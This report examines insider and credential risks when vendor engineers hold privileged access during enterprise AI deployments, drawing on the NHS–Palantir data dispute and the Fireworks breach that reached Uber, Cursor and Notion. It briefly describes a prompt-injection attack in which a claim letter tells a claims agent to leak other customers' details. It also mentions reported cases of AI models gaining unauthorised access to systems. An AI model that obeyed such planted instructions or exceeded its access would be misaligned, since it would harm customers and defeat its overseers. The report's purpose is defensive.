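# Security risks from vendor engineers with privileged access during enterprise AI deployments

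## Who the vendor engineers are and what they can reach

Companies and governments that adopt AI often give the seller's engineers access to their computer systems to install it. The engineers need powerful accounts because connecting a model to a claims database or a payroll system means reading protected data and changing settings that ordinary staff cannot change. These accounts let people the customer does not employ read, alter or break data and systems it depends on. Some customers also run the model on their own machines, which puts the seller at risk too, because its most valuable files are then stored on hardware the customer controls.

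Vendor engineers who work inside a customer's organisation are usually called forward-deployed engineers. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) describes a software engineer on the vendor's payroll who makes the product do one particular job for the customer, often working on the customer's premises and infrastructure. Rijo says AI products rarely work on arrival because the data sits in old systems, each company has its own workflows, and security rules stop outside tools from connecting. The customer's own staff put those security barriers up on purpose, and part of the engineer's job is to get the product through them.

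### A role that began at Palantir

The role of forward-deployed engineer comes from Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments and large firms. Shyam Sankar, now its chief technology officer, says he coined the title in 2007; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz dates it to 2011. Palantir's early customers were intelligence and defence agencies, where even a demonstration could take weeks of security clearances and non-disclosure agreements, so sending engineers to the customer was easier than shipping software. According to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025), the company had more forward-deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers until 2016. Some of them worked on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks.

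Their work there changed over time. *The Dirty Secret of Forward Deployed Engineering* (Meurer, 2026), a talk by an engineer who spent five years at Palantir, gives rough dates for the stages. Around 2008, engineers kept the customer's installation running, which meant connecting to the machine, installing releases, and coming in at two in the morning when someone had unplugged it. By 2012 the software was stable but had no data in it, and engineers had to connect data from twenty different places. By 2016 they were building custom applications on top, and by 2020 they were teaching customers to do the work themselves. Meurer stresses that each new duty was added to the earlier ones.

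Permissions accumulate in the same way. Engineers need an administrator's account to keep a server running, and permission to read every source to connect data. For custom applications they also need permission to write, because in Meurer's experience a dashboard that cannot change the underlying records loses its usefulness. An AI agent that acts on customer files needs all of these permissions from the start.

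An integrator is a third firm, such as a consultancy, that connects a vendor's product to a customer's systems. Job titles no longer distinguish an integrator's staff from the vendor's own engineers. The consultancy Deloitte advertises for staff under the title *Palantir Forward Deployed Engineer*, and Fourth Age's *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* acknowledges that firms like itself, which sell services to Palantir's customers, call their consultants forward-deployed engineers by default. Fourth Age argues that a typical IT consultant follows an existing plan, while a forward-deployed engineer takes on a whole problem and works out the steps. Fourth Age has a commercial interest in this distinction, but if it is right, the customer will find it harder to list in advance what the engineer will need to open. An integrator adds a separate complication because it is a second outside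 firm with its own staff, laptops and passwords.

A remote support engineer connects from the vendor's office to fix a reported fault in one product, then disconnects. Forward-deployed engineers stay for weeks or months and work on the systems around the product. According to Rijo, those at OpenAI write code directly on customers' infrastructure, which the company's solutions architects rarely do. Palantir expects its forward-deployed engineers to spend only about a quarter of their time on site, and Anthropic's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer* asks for 25 to 50 per cent travel. They presumably do much of the remaining work over a network, so customers should expect to provide remote access too.

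### The numbers in 2026

Advertisements for forward-deployed jobs rose more than 1,000 per cent between January and August 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, while technology postings as a whole grew 13 per cent, according to labour-market data in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026). Postings count vacancies rather than people, but the companies' spending also suggests growth. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* counts roughly $9 billion that four providers committed between early May and mid-July 2026.

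OpenAI (2026) announced the largest investment on 11 May. The OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI controls, has more than $4 billion of initial investment and 19 partners, which are investment firms, consultancies and integrators. OpenAI agreed at the same time to buy Tomoro, an engineering consultancy with about 150 forward-deployed engineers and deployment specialists. An agreement to buy another firm would bring the total to "hundreds", according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*. Both purchases still needed regulatory approval when OpenAI announced them.

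Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) described a venture with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs a week before OpenAI's launch. Forrester values the venture at $1.5 billion. It opened in July under the name Ode with Anthropic. Hellman & Friedman (2026) say its core is engineers from Anthropic and the staff of Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May. Parekh (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal* in *AI*, puts the engineering team at roughly 160.

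The cloud companies work on a larger scale. Amazon is putting $1 billion into a forward-deployed organisation at AWS, its cloud division, and says it will embed "thousands" of engineers with customers. Microsoft announced $2.5 billion and 6,000 "industry and engineering experts" for a unit it calls Microsoft Frontier Company. However, Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that the 6,000 include salespeople and that the unit looks like a makeover of existing consulting groups.

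The AI developers have a few hundred such engineers each, and the cloud companies and integrators have thousands. A customer that buys a famous model may well find that the people with accounts on its systems work for a cloud company or integrator rather than the model's developer. Smaller customers worry me mainly because of their staffing. Ode's intended clients include community banks and regional health systems, which Anthropic says lack the in-house resources to build and run AI systems. They will also have few people to supervise the engineers who do that work.

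### What the engineers hold, and how it causes harm

Privileged access is permission to change settings, read protected data or manage other accounts, beyond what an ordinary user has. At an insurer, for example, a claims handler can open the claims assigned to her, while a privileged account can open every claim or change the rule that decides who sees which. Least privilege is the principle that an account gets only the permissions its current task needs. A service account is one used by a program rather than a person, and AI agents work through these accounts. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

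Insider risk is the risk that someone with authorised access causes harm, on purpose or by mistake. This definition is wider than everyday usage because it does not require bad intent. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) trace it through official American documents and find two elements: the insider has authorised access and does damage, "wittingly or unwittingly". An engineer's access can cause harm in four ways.

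Malice is the most obvious risk, though the word doesn't suit some insiders who cause harm deliberately. Edward Snowden leaked secrets from the US National Security Agency while working there as a contractor, and he believed he was serving the public. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco, denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network. Childs was an employee, but a vendor's engineer who alone holds the administrator's password could do the same.

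Vendor engineers can cause damage by accident. An engineer with two windows open might run a clean-up script on the live database, believing it to be the test copy. The damage depends on what the account can reach, whether or not the engineer meant to cause it.

An attacker can steal an engineer's credentials even if the engineer has done nothing wrong or has only opened a malicious attachment. A stolen password, key or signed-in session gives an outsider an insider's access, and the customer's systems register a valid account doing permitted things. An engineer who serves several customers may hold credentials for more than one of them.

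A vendor can tell its engineer to collect more than the contract allows, and a state can compel the vendor by law or threaten the engineer's family. An engineer under such pressure acts knowingly, though perhaps unwillingly. Vetting engineers beforehand does little to prevent this, because honest, competent engineers who passed every check can still be pressured. It also does little to prevent password theft. Narrower permissions limit the damage in all four cases.

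Pistillo and colleagues count the AI model itself as a newer kind of insider. They argue that a model with authorised access can leak information, commit sabotage or make mistakes as a person can, and that insider-risk programmes written for "personnel" may miss it. Much of their evidence comes from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that it may not carry over to ordinary use. But Anthropic has since reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. This matters to customers because the vendor's engineers leave behind a program that has its own account.

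### Distrust in both directions

Customers fear for their data and the systems that run their business, and part of that fear concerns what the engineers learn in the ordinary course of the job. Anthropic asks its forward-deployed engineers to identify "repeatable deployment patterns" and pass insights back to its product teams. Palantir built much of its Foundry platform that way. *Reflections on Palantir*, an essay by a former engineer, describes field staff doing tedious data work by hand at customers' sites until product engineers wrote tools to automate it. A customer may benefit from better tools but still worry about how much of its own method will reach competitors through them. At NHS England, whose national data platform runs on Palantir's software, the worry extends to patients' records.

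Vendors make promises about how they handle customer data. Microsoft pledges not to use customers' data and intellectual property to train models "in ways that commoditize what differentiates them", which is narrower than a pledge not to train on them at all. Amazon says customer data never leaves "the customer's governance framework", which is a set of rules rather than a location.

The developer worries that someone will steal the model's weights. Usually the weights stay in data centres run by the developer or its cloud provider, and the customer queries the model over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut off an account. In an on-premises installation, the model runs on hardware the customer controls, and the developer loses these safeguards. Administrators employed by the customer or an integrator work on the machines that store the weights, and the developer cannot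 shut down a stolen copy. Developers therefore look to hardware that hides the weights even from the machine's owner. They have little choice about on-premises installation with some customers, because a network cut off from the public internet needs its own copy of the model. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on the US Department of War's classified networks.

### An invented example: the bank and its claims agent

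A hypothetical bank hosts six engineers from an AI vendor to build an AI agent that handles customers' claims about disputed card payments and fraud. The agent reads each claim, gathers the evidence and drafts a decision. It also issues refunds below a set amount itself. The engineers work in a test environment for nine weeks, put the agent into live service in week ten and leave at the end of week twelve.

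Real engagements look much like this. AWS sends five or six engineers to a client for about 45 days, according to Quartz (2026). 赵, citing the *Wall Street Journal* in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, reports that OpenAI's teams have one to five engineers and stay for months or years; one team helped the Spanish bank BBVA build a tool for analysing credit risk. The table lists what the six engineers and their software would plausibly need.

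| Type | Item | Purpose | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Six named accounts in the bank's staff directory | Signing in to laptops, email and the ticket system | Internal documents, and whatever each account's groups can see |
| Account | Six accounts on the code repository | Writing and reviewing the agent's code | Source code, and any passwords left in it |
| Account | Administrator role in the test environment | Creating servers, databases and further accounts | Everything in the test environment |
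| Account | Release role in the live environment, from week ten | Installing the agent and fixing faults | The agent's settings, including its refund limit |
| Service account | Build pipeline | Testing and installing new code automatically | The power to run code in the live environment |
| Service account | Data pipeline | Copying claims and account records every night | Customer records in bulk |
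| Service account | The claims agent | Reading claims, recording decisions, issuing refunds | Customer files, and money up to the limit |
| Key | Access key for the vendor's model | Sending requests to the model | Use of the model at the bank's expense |
| Key | Passwords and tokens in the bank's secrets store | Letting the agent's connectors sign in to other systems | Each system whose password is in the store |
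| Key | Decryption key for the document archive | Opening scanned letters and identity papers | Every document in the archive |
| Network connection | Encrypted remote access from outside the bank | Working on days off site | The internal network, as far as the account allows |
| Network connection | Firewall opening to the core banking system | Checking payments against a claim | A route from the project's servers to the bank's ledger |
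| Network connection | Outbound link to the vendor's model service | Carrying claim text out and answers back | A route by which data can leave the bank |
| Network connection | Error reports to the vendor | Diagnosing faults | Fragments of customer data inside the reports |
| Data store | Claims database | Supplying the agent's cases | Every claim, open or closed |
| Data store | Core banking records | Confirming who paid whom | Names, balances and transactions |
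| Data store | Document archive | Supplying evidence for claims | Letters, identity papers and call recordings |
| Data store | Test copy of past claims | Measuring the agent's accuracy | Real customers' data outside the live system's protections |
| Data store | Search index of policies and old cases | Helping the agent find precedents | The text of past claims |
| Data store | The agent's logs | Tracing mistakes | Prompts and answers, customer details included |
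| Data store | Model weights, only in an on-premises installation | Running the model inside the bank | A complete copy of the vendor's model |

Each row has a reasonable purpose, and a manager who reviewed them one at a time might approve them all, but the permissions are risky in combination. An engineer with the release role can raise the agent's refund limit. The same engineer, or a thief with the engineer's password, can then file a false claim as a customer and let the agent pay it. The payment will appear in the bank's records under the agent's service account.

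## Accounts and roles inside the customer's systems

A careful bank would start the six engineers on one data store and add others as the work required, rather than grant all those permissions on the first day. Each addition needs someone's approval, and people trying to save time on approvals tend to replace narrow permissions with broad ones.

Suppose the engineers begin with the test copy of past claims. In the second week they find that the agent cannot tell whether a disputed payment went through, so they apply to read the core banking records. Another department owns those records, and its manager asks for the purpose, the fields and the end date. The document archive's owner asks for the same details. The project uses six data stores, excluding any model weights, so six engineers who need all of them must file 36 applications. Faults lead to more applications, because an engineer tracing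 a wrong refund does not know which store holds the mistake until she has looked. By week five the project manager proposes a single role with access to all the stores. This would end the engineers' wait, spare the data owners further reviews and make the deadline look achievable again, but nobody in the meeting represents the customers whose records the role would expose.

The broad role may open the same files that day as 36 small permissions would, but it usually covers whatever the environment contains, including data that arrives after the approval. An administrator role may also let its holder change security settings and other people's permissions, so the limits on the account depend partly on the person using it. The bank also loses a record of why an engineer needed each data store. Separate applications would have stated those reasons, and a reviewer could have compared them with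 what she opened.

### Why data preparation is the exposed stage

Engineers need the widest access while they prepare data, when the records still contain names. Data from different systems arrives with duplicates, gaps and inconsistent formats. To decide whether two records for J. Smith refer to the same person, software has to compare birth dates, addresses and reference numbers, so the customer can't remove those details until the matching is finished.

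NHS England does this work in its National Data Integration Tenant, a closed-off part of the Federated Data Platform. The platform links data held across the health service. A consortium led by Palantir supplies it (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). The platform is not an AI model, but an AI deployment needs the same preparation.

NHS England's *FDP Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025) describes how the tenant processes hospital records. Hospitals submit the records, and the tenant's software rejects any that fail its validation rules. It archives the raw submission, then matches patients against an index that is built from national demographic records and includes past and current addresses. It adds calculated facts such as length of stay, and sometimes links the records to another data set. Records bound for analysis then pass through separate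 software, supplied by the data company IQVIA, that replaces names and numbers with codes. Before this replacement, the tenant may hold a patient's name, address, NHS number, diagnoses, religion and genetic data, according to NHS England's *National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT) Federated Data Platform (FDP) product privacy notice*.

Engineers have good reason to see some personal data. If two records fail to match because a clerk swapped the day and month of a birth date, replacing the date with a code will hide the error. Invented test records help engineers with faults they already know about, but less with undiscovered ones.

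### NHS England's administrator role

NHS England's 2025 design divided the tenant into project workspaces so that each engineer would see only the minimum data for a task. A manager verified each person's need for access, and one senior official then approved it. Each person also had to pass a criminal-record check, complete training and work from within the UK. Anyone who wanted identifiable records applied for "clear data access" to particular data sets. Engineers use "clear data" to mean confidential patient data.

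In April 2026 a senior NHS data official wrote an internal briefing, seen by the *Financial Times*, about a broader arrangement in which a new "admin" role would give Palantir staff, and possibly consultants, "unlimited access" to the tenant and its identifiable records. Digital Health News' *Palantir to be granted 'unlimited access' to NHS patient data* (2026) reports that NHS England had meant broad access only for its own security-cleared employees, but external workers then asked for the same permissions because separate applications were "too inconvenient". The Next Web's *NHS England gives Palantir contractors broader access to patient data* (2026) describes the change as replacing many approvals with one. The official warned of a "risk of loss of public confidence" and recommended a cap on the number of outside administrators, with time limits and regular reviews.

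The inconvenience of individual applications is hard to judge from outside. According to Health Tech World, NHS England explained that they were slow because the platform contains hundreds of data sets. But in its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*, NHS England says the tenant holds only "a small number of data sets" so far. It may be counting different things in the two statements. If the smaller figure is the relevant one, the case for replacing individual applications looks weaker.

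According to NHS England's response, three Palantir engineers had administrator access to the tenant to provide round-the-clock support, manage platform-wide settings and maintain security. On 15 June 2026, a further 33 engineers from various suppliers had narrower access to particular projects, where they wrote code and checked new products. Five days earlier, the health minister Merron (2026), in *NHS: Databases*, had told the House of Lords that there were 22 such contractors: 19 from Palantir or its consortium, one from the IT firm Mastek and two from NHS trusts. NHS England says the number fluctuates because access is temporary, though the two counts may also reflect different dates or definitions.

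It is also unclear how new the administrator role was. Another health minister, Preet Kaur Gill (2026), told Parliament on 1 June that the total had historically been three or four external contractors. That seems inconsistent with an April briefing that described the role as still to come. Perhaps Palantir's support engineers already had the technical powers and the new role would have extended those powers to others. Gill also counted three Palantir administrators in the platform's national instance, which is separate from the tenant.

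NHS England says that outside administrators need security clearance and senior approval, and that it must reconfirm their access every three months. It also says that one of its teams reviews the activity logs each month and that downloads are off by default. Most of these safeguards control who becomes an administrator or help to catch misuse afterwards. They do less to limit what an administrator can open. NHS England manages more than 400 national data collections and expects the tenant to take over most of the flows that now pass through an older platform. Unless it narrows the administrator role, an approval given while the tenant is nearly empty could later cover far more records.

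### The error in the published assessment

UK law requires an organisation to complete a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The assessment sets out who will see the data and what could go wrong. In the tenant's assessment, NHS England wrote that "only NHSE Staff" with a genuine need would access directly identifiable records. In the same document, it named Palantir as a processor of personal data in the tenant, meaning a firm that handles data on the customer's instructions. The January 2026 privacy notice described Palantir as processing de-identified data.

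The National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, advises the health service on confidentiality. Her office and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, had both reviewed the assessment. On 3 June she said she had not known that contractors could see identifiable records until she saw media reports, which the programme team then confirmed (National Data Guardian, 2026). Ministers had relied on the same paperwork. On 28 May Gill told Parliament that NHS England maintained its assessments to reflect the platform's design and operation, and on 1 June cited them as a place where the rules for supplier access were set out.

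She apologised at a hearing on 16 June but maintained that only the description had been wrong, and that correcting it "did not change who has access to the data" (Health and Social Care Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Ayub Bhayat, NHS England's data director, added that the questions and answers on its website had been clear since January 2024. NHS England has also apologised and says it is reviewing permissions to reduce supplier access where that is safe and practical.

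A wrong description still matters, because outside reviewers examined an arrangement that differed from the one in operation. NHS England rated the likelihood of harm from an insider deliberately identifying patients as "remote", and the first safeguard it listed was the limited number of staff with access. That rating is hard to test without an accurate list of those staff and their employers.

NHS England says that the supplier access is technically necessary. In her update of 28 July, Byrne said that her office was "not in a position to independently verify that assessment". Her office has no investigatory powers and takes no part in running the platform, so it could neither confirm nor reject the claim. Gill's answer of 1 June relies on NHS England's conclusion that the platform needs some administrators, including outside office hours. That conclusion does not establish whether people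 who maintain the platform must also be able to read patients' records. An independent engineer with access to the tenant could test this by removing the permission to read records from a maintenance account and seeing which jobs fail.

### Palantir's reply and the critics' case

Digital Health News' *Data guardian seeks clarification on Palantir patient data access* (2026) quotes a post in which Louis Mosley, executive vice chair of Palantir UK, replied that "unlimited" described a technical permission inside "one staging environment", not unlimited access to NHS patient data. Techopedia also reports him saying that fewer than five UK-based employees were involved, all vetted. Mosley is right about the scope, since access to the tenant does not open the rest of the platform. But this staging environment holds real patients' records, although the term may suggest dummy data.

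Even perfect access controls cannot stop a person who is allowed to open a record from photographing the screen. A Palantir spokesperson therefore overstated what such controls can do by telling the *Financial Times* that using the data for anything beyond the customer's instructions would be "technically impossible". NHS England says engineers in the tenant could access identifiable data, though they do not do so routinely, and the three administrators help to configure and secure the platform.

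Saif Abed, who advises health organisations on cybersecurity, warned that the NHS was one compromised administrator or malicious insider away from an enormous breach. His argument carries weight because it requires no bad intent from Palantir, and it would apply equally to an NHS employee in the same role. Martin Wrigley, an MP at the June hearing, objected that engineers could enter whenever they wanted without giving a reason, which Gill denied. He also questioned an audit in which NHS England checks NHS England. Sam Smith of the campaign group medConfidential blamed a "culture of fear" that kept expert staff from speaking up, according to The Next Web's *NHS England admits its paperwork hid that Palantir staff can see identifiable…*

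In April, NHS staff complained that Palantir's engineers had NHS email accounts. Such an account can make a supplier's engineer look like a colleague to the people who receive her requests, even though it is not privileged access.

Neither Byrne nor these critics produced evidence that an engineer had misused a patient's record. The documents show that supplier staff were permitted to see identifiable data and that NHS England described this permission wrongly. The lack of a reported breach is mildly reassuring, though detecting one depends on NHS England's own monitoring.

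The dispute is now about the contract. *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that in July the Health and Social Care Committee urged the government to drop the platform, citing "serious mistrust" of Palantir. By the end of September, 44,000 people had filed data protection objections, according to *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government still extended the contract by two years in November. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new tender will begin in the second half of 2027. Palantir's engineers may therefore support the tenant until 2029, while NHS England moves more data into it.

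### Whose permissions an agent inherits

Engineers also decide what their software can access. An AI agent usually works through several data connectors, which are programs that sign in to one system and pass its data to another. Each connector needs its own account or must use someone else's sign-in.

The quickest way to give the connector access is through the engineer's own account. At the bank, she signs in to the document archive and approves the connection, and the archive issues a token, a string of characters that lets the software act in her name. Unless she restricts the token, the connector can open whatever she can. If she holds the broad project role, a connector meant to fetch one letter at a time can read the whole archive. Closing her account after she leaves may also break the connector, which gives the bank a reason to keep the account open.

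An agent can instead use the permissions of the person it is working for. When a claims handler asks about a case, the agent finds only what she could have found herself. This works for answering questions, but the bank's agent also works through claims overnight, when no handler is signed in. It needs a service account with its own permissions for that.

The agent's permissions can easily exceed any employee's. Suppose the bank has 40 claims handlers with 60 open claims each. Each handler can access only her own 60, while the agent serves all 40 handlers and can access 2,400. It also reads banking records and identity papers kept by other departments, and it pays small refunds, although banks commonly have one employee approve a payment and another send it.

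Building agents by trial and error makes this worse. Engineers add a permission when an agent stops with an error for lack of it, but they rarely remove unneeded ones because the agent runs normally with them. Permissions therefore tend to accumulate over weeks of work. Some older systems offer only full access or none, so even a careful engineer has little choice but to grant full access.

If the agent uses its own account to answer questions, a handler who cannot open a colleague's claim may be able to get information about it by asking the agent. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its wide permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. A fraudster could submit a claim with a letter telling the agent to include other customers'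 details in its reply. If the agent followed the instruction, the damage would depend on what its account could open.

### Setting least privilege for the claims agent

To apply least privilege, the bank should base the claims agent's permissions on its tasks and ignore the permissions of the engineer who built it. NHS England applies a similar principle to people, called purpose-based access, in which permission depends on why someone needs the data as well as on their job.

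| Task | Convenient permission | Narrower permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read a claim | The whole claims database | The claim in hand, until the agent finishes it |
| Check a payment | Free searches of core banking records | One query that confirms a given payment's date, amount and recipient |
| Read the evidence | The archive's decryption key | Documents attached to that claim, which the archive decrypts itself |
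| Record a decision | Power to edit any claim | Power to add a decision, but not to change or delete earlier ones |
| Pay a refund | Power to send payments, with the limit in the agent's own settings | Power to request a refund from a payments service that enforces the limit |
| Answer a handler | The agent's own account | The handler's permissions |

The refund row fixes a flaw in the original design, which let an engineer with the release role raise the agent's limit and then file a false claim. If the limit is in a payments service that the project's engineers cannot change, that engineer would need someone else's help to raise it. The service should also return money only to the account that made the disputed payment.

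A connector can be limited to certain locations as well as to certain data. NHS England's tenant needs daily updates from the national demographic records held on an older platform. That platform places the data in a dedicated storage location, where the tenant collects it, so the connector doesn't need to search the rest of the platform. The data still includes names and addresses, so the storage location needs its own protection.

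The build pipeline, the data pipeline and the agent should each have a separate account, because a shared account would combine all their permissions. The test and live environments need separate accounts too. Before launch, the bank can run the agent on test cases, record which permissions it uses and remove the rest. This will miss permissions needed only in rare cases, such as a claim on a dead customer's account, which may not come up in two weeks of testing. When the agent lacks a permission it needs, it should pass the claim to a human handler, and a named employee of the bank should decide whether to widen the account. That employee has to answer quickly, because if each request takes a week, the project manager will propose one broad role for the agent as well.

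## Stolen vendor credentials and trusted connections

A thief with a vendor's password or key looks like the vendor to the customer's system, which can check that the credential is genuine but not who is using it. Engineers usually have to confirm a sign-in with a second proof, such as a code on a phone. Software that runs unattended cannot do that, so a thief often needs only a copy of its key.

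Many intrusion alarms detect repeated wrong passwords, known malicious software or attempts to exploit a flaw. A thief who signs in with stolen credentials may do none of these things. Other alarms compare an account's activity with its past activity, but a vendor's ordinary work can look a lot like theft. At the hypothetical bank, the data pipeline copies claims in bulk every night, and the engineers sign in from outside on irregular days. A thief who copied the same claims at the same hour would leave nearly the same log entries. The thief's network address might differ, but that helps only if the bank has already decided which addresses the vendor may use.

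### The breach at Fireworks

Fireworks AI is an American company that runs and trains open AI models for other businesses. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Some customers store data with Fireworks, and some give it keys to their own storage.

On 6 October 2026 Fireworks found someone misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's first bulletin, which said the intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs, which are automated tests of a model. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and developers often keep keys in them. The exposed variables included keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks, so someone with Fireworks' credentials could collect those of several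 customers. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models or data sets.

Fireworks revised that on 9 November, after its investigators found that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets, data sets and unfinished models. Fireworks blames a criminal group that resells stolen access to AI models, a trade known as LLMjacking. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) points out that this attribution is Fireworks' own. The company has not explained how the thieves first got its credentials.

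The three customers that have published accounts of what they lost are Uber, the workspace company Notion, and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The dates below come from David, 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) and Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds the misuse of its internal credentials |
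| 7 October | An attacker uses stolen credentials to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks notifies Uber, which cuts the connection; Fireworks publishes its first bulletin |
| 24 October | An attacker reaches Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace distributes a malicious extension for about 11 hours |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers accessed a small set of data |
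| 3 November | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the attackers may have reached customer data |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes its second notice; Notion contacts affected customers |
| 10 November | Uber files breach notices with state attorneys general |

All three companies trace their losses to Fireworks. David cautions that nobody has confirmed a single intrusion behind them.

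### Uber's storage and Uber's silent alarms

The cloud storage that Uber had set up for Fireworks' work contained images of drivers' licences. The attacker extracted names, home addresses, birth dates and licence numbers from them, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). Uber said that its security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid, and that the credentials gave access to no other Uber system. Uber had apparently limited its vendor's access to that storage, which kept the attacker out of other systems but did not protect the licence data.

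Published accounts disagree about where the data was. *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People* (Arghire, 2026) describes hackers stealing it from the provider, while *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (Bureau of AI, 2026) refers to Uber's account with that provider. *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* (Oversight Institute) places the data in a cloud environment that Uber created for the provider and Uber's own cloud security team managed. This version is the most specific, and it explains why Uber discussed its own alerts, which it would have had no reason to expect if the attacker had been reading files on Fireworks' computers. So the credentials came from Fireworks, but the stolen data was in storage that Uber was responsible for monitoring.

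Uber puts the number of drivers affected across the United States at 149,346. Early reports gave 7,870, which is the sum of the figures for Rhode Island, Massachusetts and South Carolina, according to EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026). The count for Illinois was still pending then, and California had not published one.

The timing is more troubling than either dispute. The attacker read Uber's data a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse and two days before Fireworks told Uber. If Fireworks had warned Uber on 6 October, Uber might have disabled the credentials in time. Fireworks may not have known by then which customers were at risk, and warning all of them would have made many replace keys unnecessarily, though most would probably have accepted that. Uber did not establish until 13 October that the attacker had reached its data,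 according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026).

### How a read-only key led to a malicious extension

Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket, which is a container for files in the cloud. The key allowed Fireworks to read the files but not to change them. Cursor describes what followed:

1. The attacker got the key from Fireworks and copied a set of coding agent traces, which are records of an AI agent's work on a user's code. Most were from 2025, and Cursor had permission to use them for training.
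2. A few traces contained working credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to enter several online tools that Cursor uses.
3. Those tools contained archived source code, customer-support emails and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
4. With a credential from this internal data, the attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that supplies Cursor's extension marketplace.

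At most 5,000 users received the altered extension. It tried to install a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to sign in to the user's computer. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the installation failed on most machines because the extension lacked administrator rights. The extension could still add the attacker's key to the machine and send details about the machine to the attacker's server.

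The key's read-only limit worked, since nothing suggests that the attacker changed a file in the bucket. It did not help because some of the files contained credentials with wider permissions than the key itself. Very few such credentials were needed, as Cursor says the traces came from fewer than 0.05 per cent of users and that fewer than 0.01 per cent of customers had API credentials exposed. When customers assess how narrow a vendor's key is, they should therefore include the permissions of any credentials stored in the files it can open.

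Unlike Uber, Cursor detected the intruder through its own monitoring, but it has not said when or at what step of the attack. If its account is chronological, Cursor had already deactivated the Fireworks key when the malicious extension appeared. By then the attacker no longer needed that key. Cursor last saw the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked the attempt.

### Notion and the second intrusion

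Notion used Fireworks to run open models inside its product and to sort chat transcripts for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. These transcripts were the customer data exposed. Notion says the exposure affected fewer than 1 per cent of workspaces, and that most of the chats had no label identifying the writer or the workspace. The lack of labels protects people less when the text itself is revealing. Notion advised affected customers to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat.

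Fireworks first contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November about files that turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion still disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and, a day later, deleted everything it had stored there. Fireworks raised the possibility of a customer-data leak only after that. Notion was right to act before it knew how bad the breach was, although neither step could recover files the attackers had already copied.

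In its notice of 9 November, Fireworks also disclosed a second intrusion. A cloud provider that hosted its research machines had a security incident on 23 October. The next day, an attacker used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorised program on them, which exposed more customer data. Like its customers, Fireworks had now been attacked through its connection to a supplier it trusted. One unnamed person cited in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) put the number of affected files in the tens of thousands.

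杨 reports that Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened and has seen no successful intrusion into customer-facing systems since 25 October. Notion has not said which of the two intrusions exposed its data. If it was the second, nine days passed between detection and the first call to Notion.

Fireworks says it found no sign that live requests to its models leaked, and that its inference service keeps no customer prompts by default. The three customers' accounts are consistent with that, because all three lost stored files. A customer that only sends a vendor live requests is probably less exposed than one that also leaves old transcripts and test data with it.

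The first notices also understated the extent of the incidents. Fireworks initially reported stolen secrets and later added data sets, Notion's reported loss grew from test data to real chats, and Cursor first identified one tampered version of the extension and later two. I don't see bad faith in this, since investigators find more as they look. But a customer who waits for the vendor's final list before replacing keys gives the thief extra weeks to use them.

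### Vercel and Braintrust

Two earlier breaches in 2026 affected companies that hold keys for many customers. On 19 April, the web-hosting company Vercel published a bulletin about unauthorised access. AI Stats, one of its customers, replaced its internal secrets in response, even though it had no evidence that anyone had reached its users' data. AI Stats' *Security Notice* (2026) also recommended that the company's own customers, who may never have dealt with Vercel, replace their keys.

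Braintrust makes software for testing AI applications and stores customers' keys to AI providers. After a breach in May, it told all administrators with stored keys to replace them. According to SecurityWeek, at least one customer was affected, and three more reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI providers. A thief with such a key can spend the customer's money without opening any files. This is easier to notice than file theft because it shows up in usage records, and a spending limit on the key caps the loss.

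### A contractor's line into a nuclear plant

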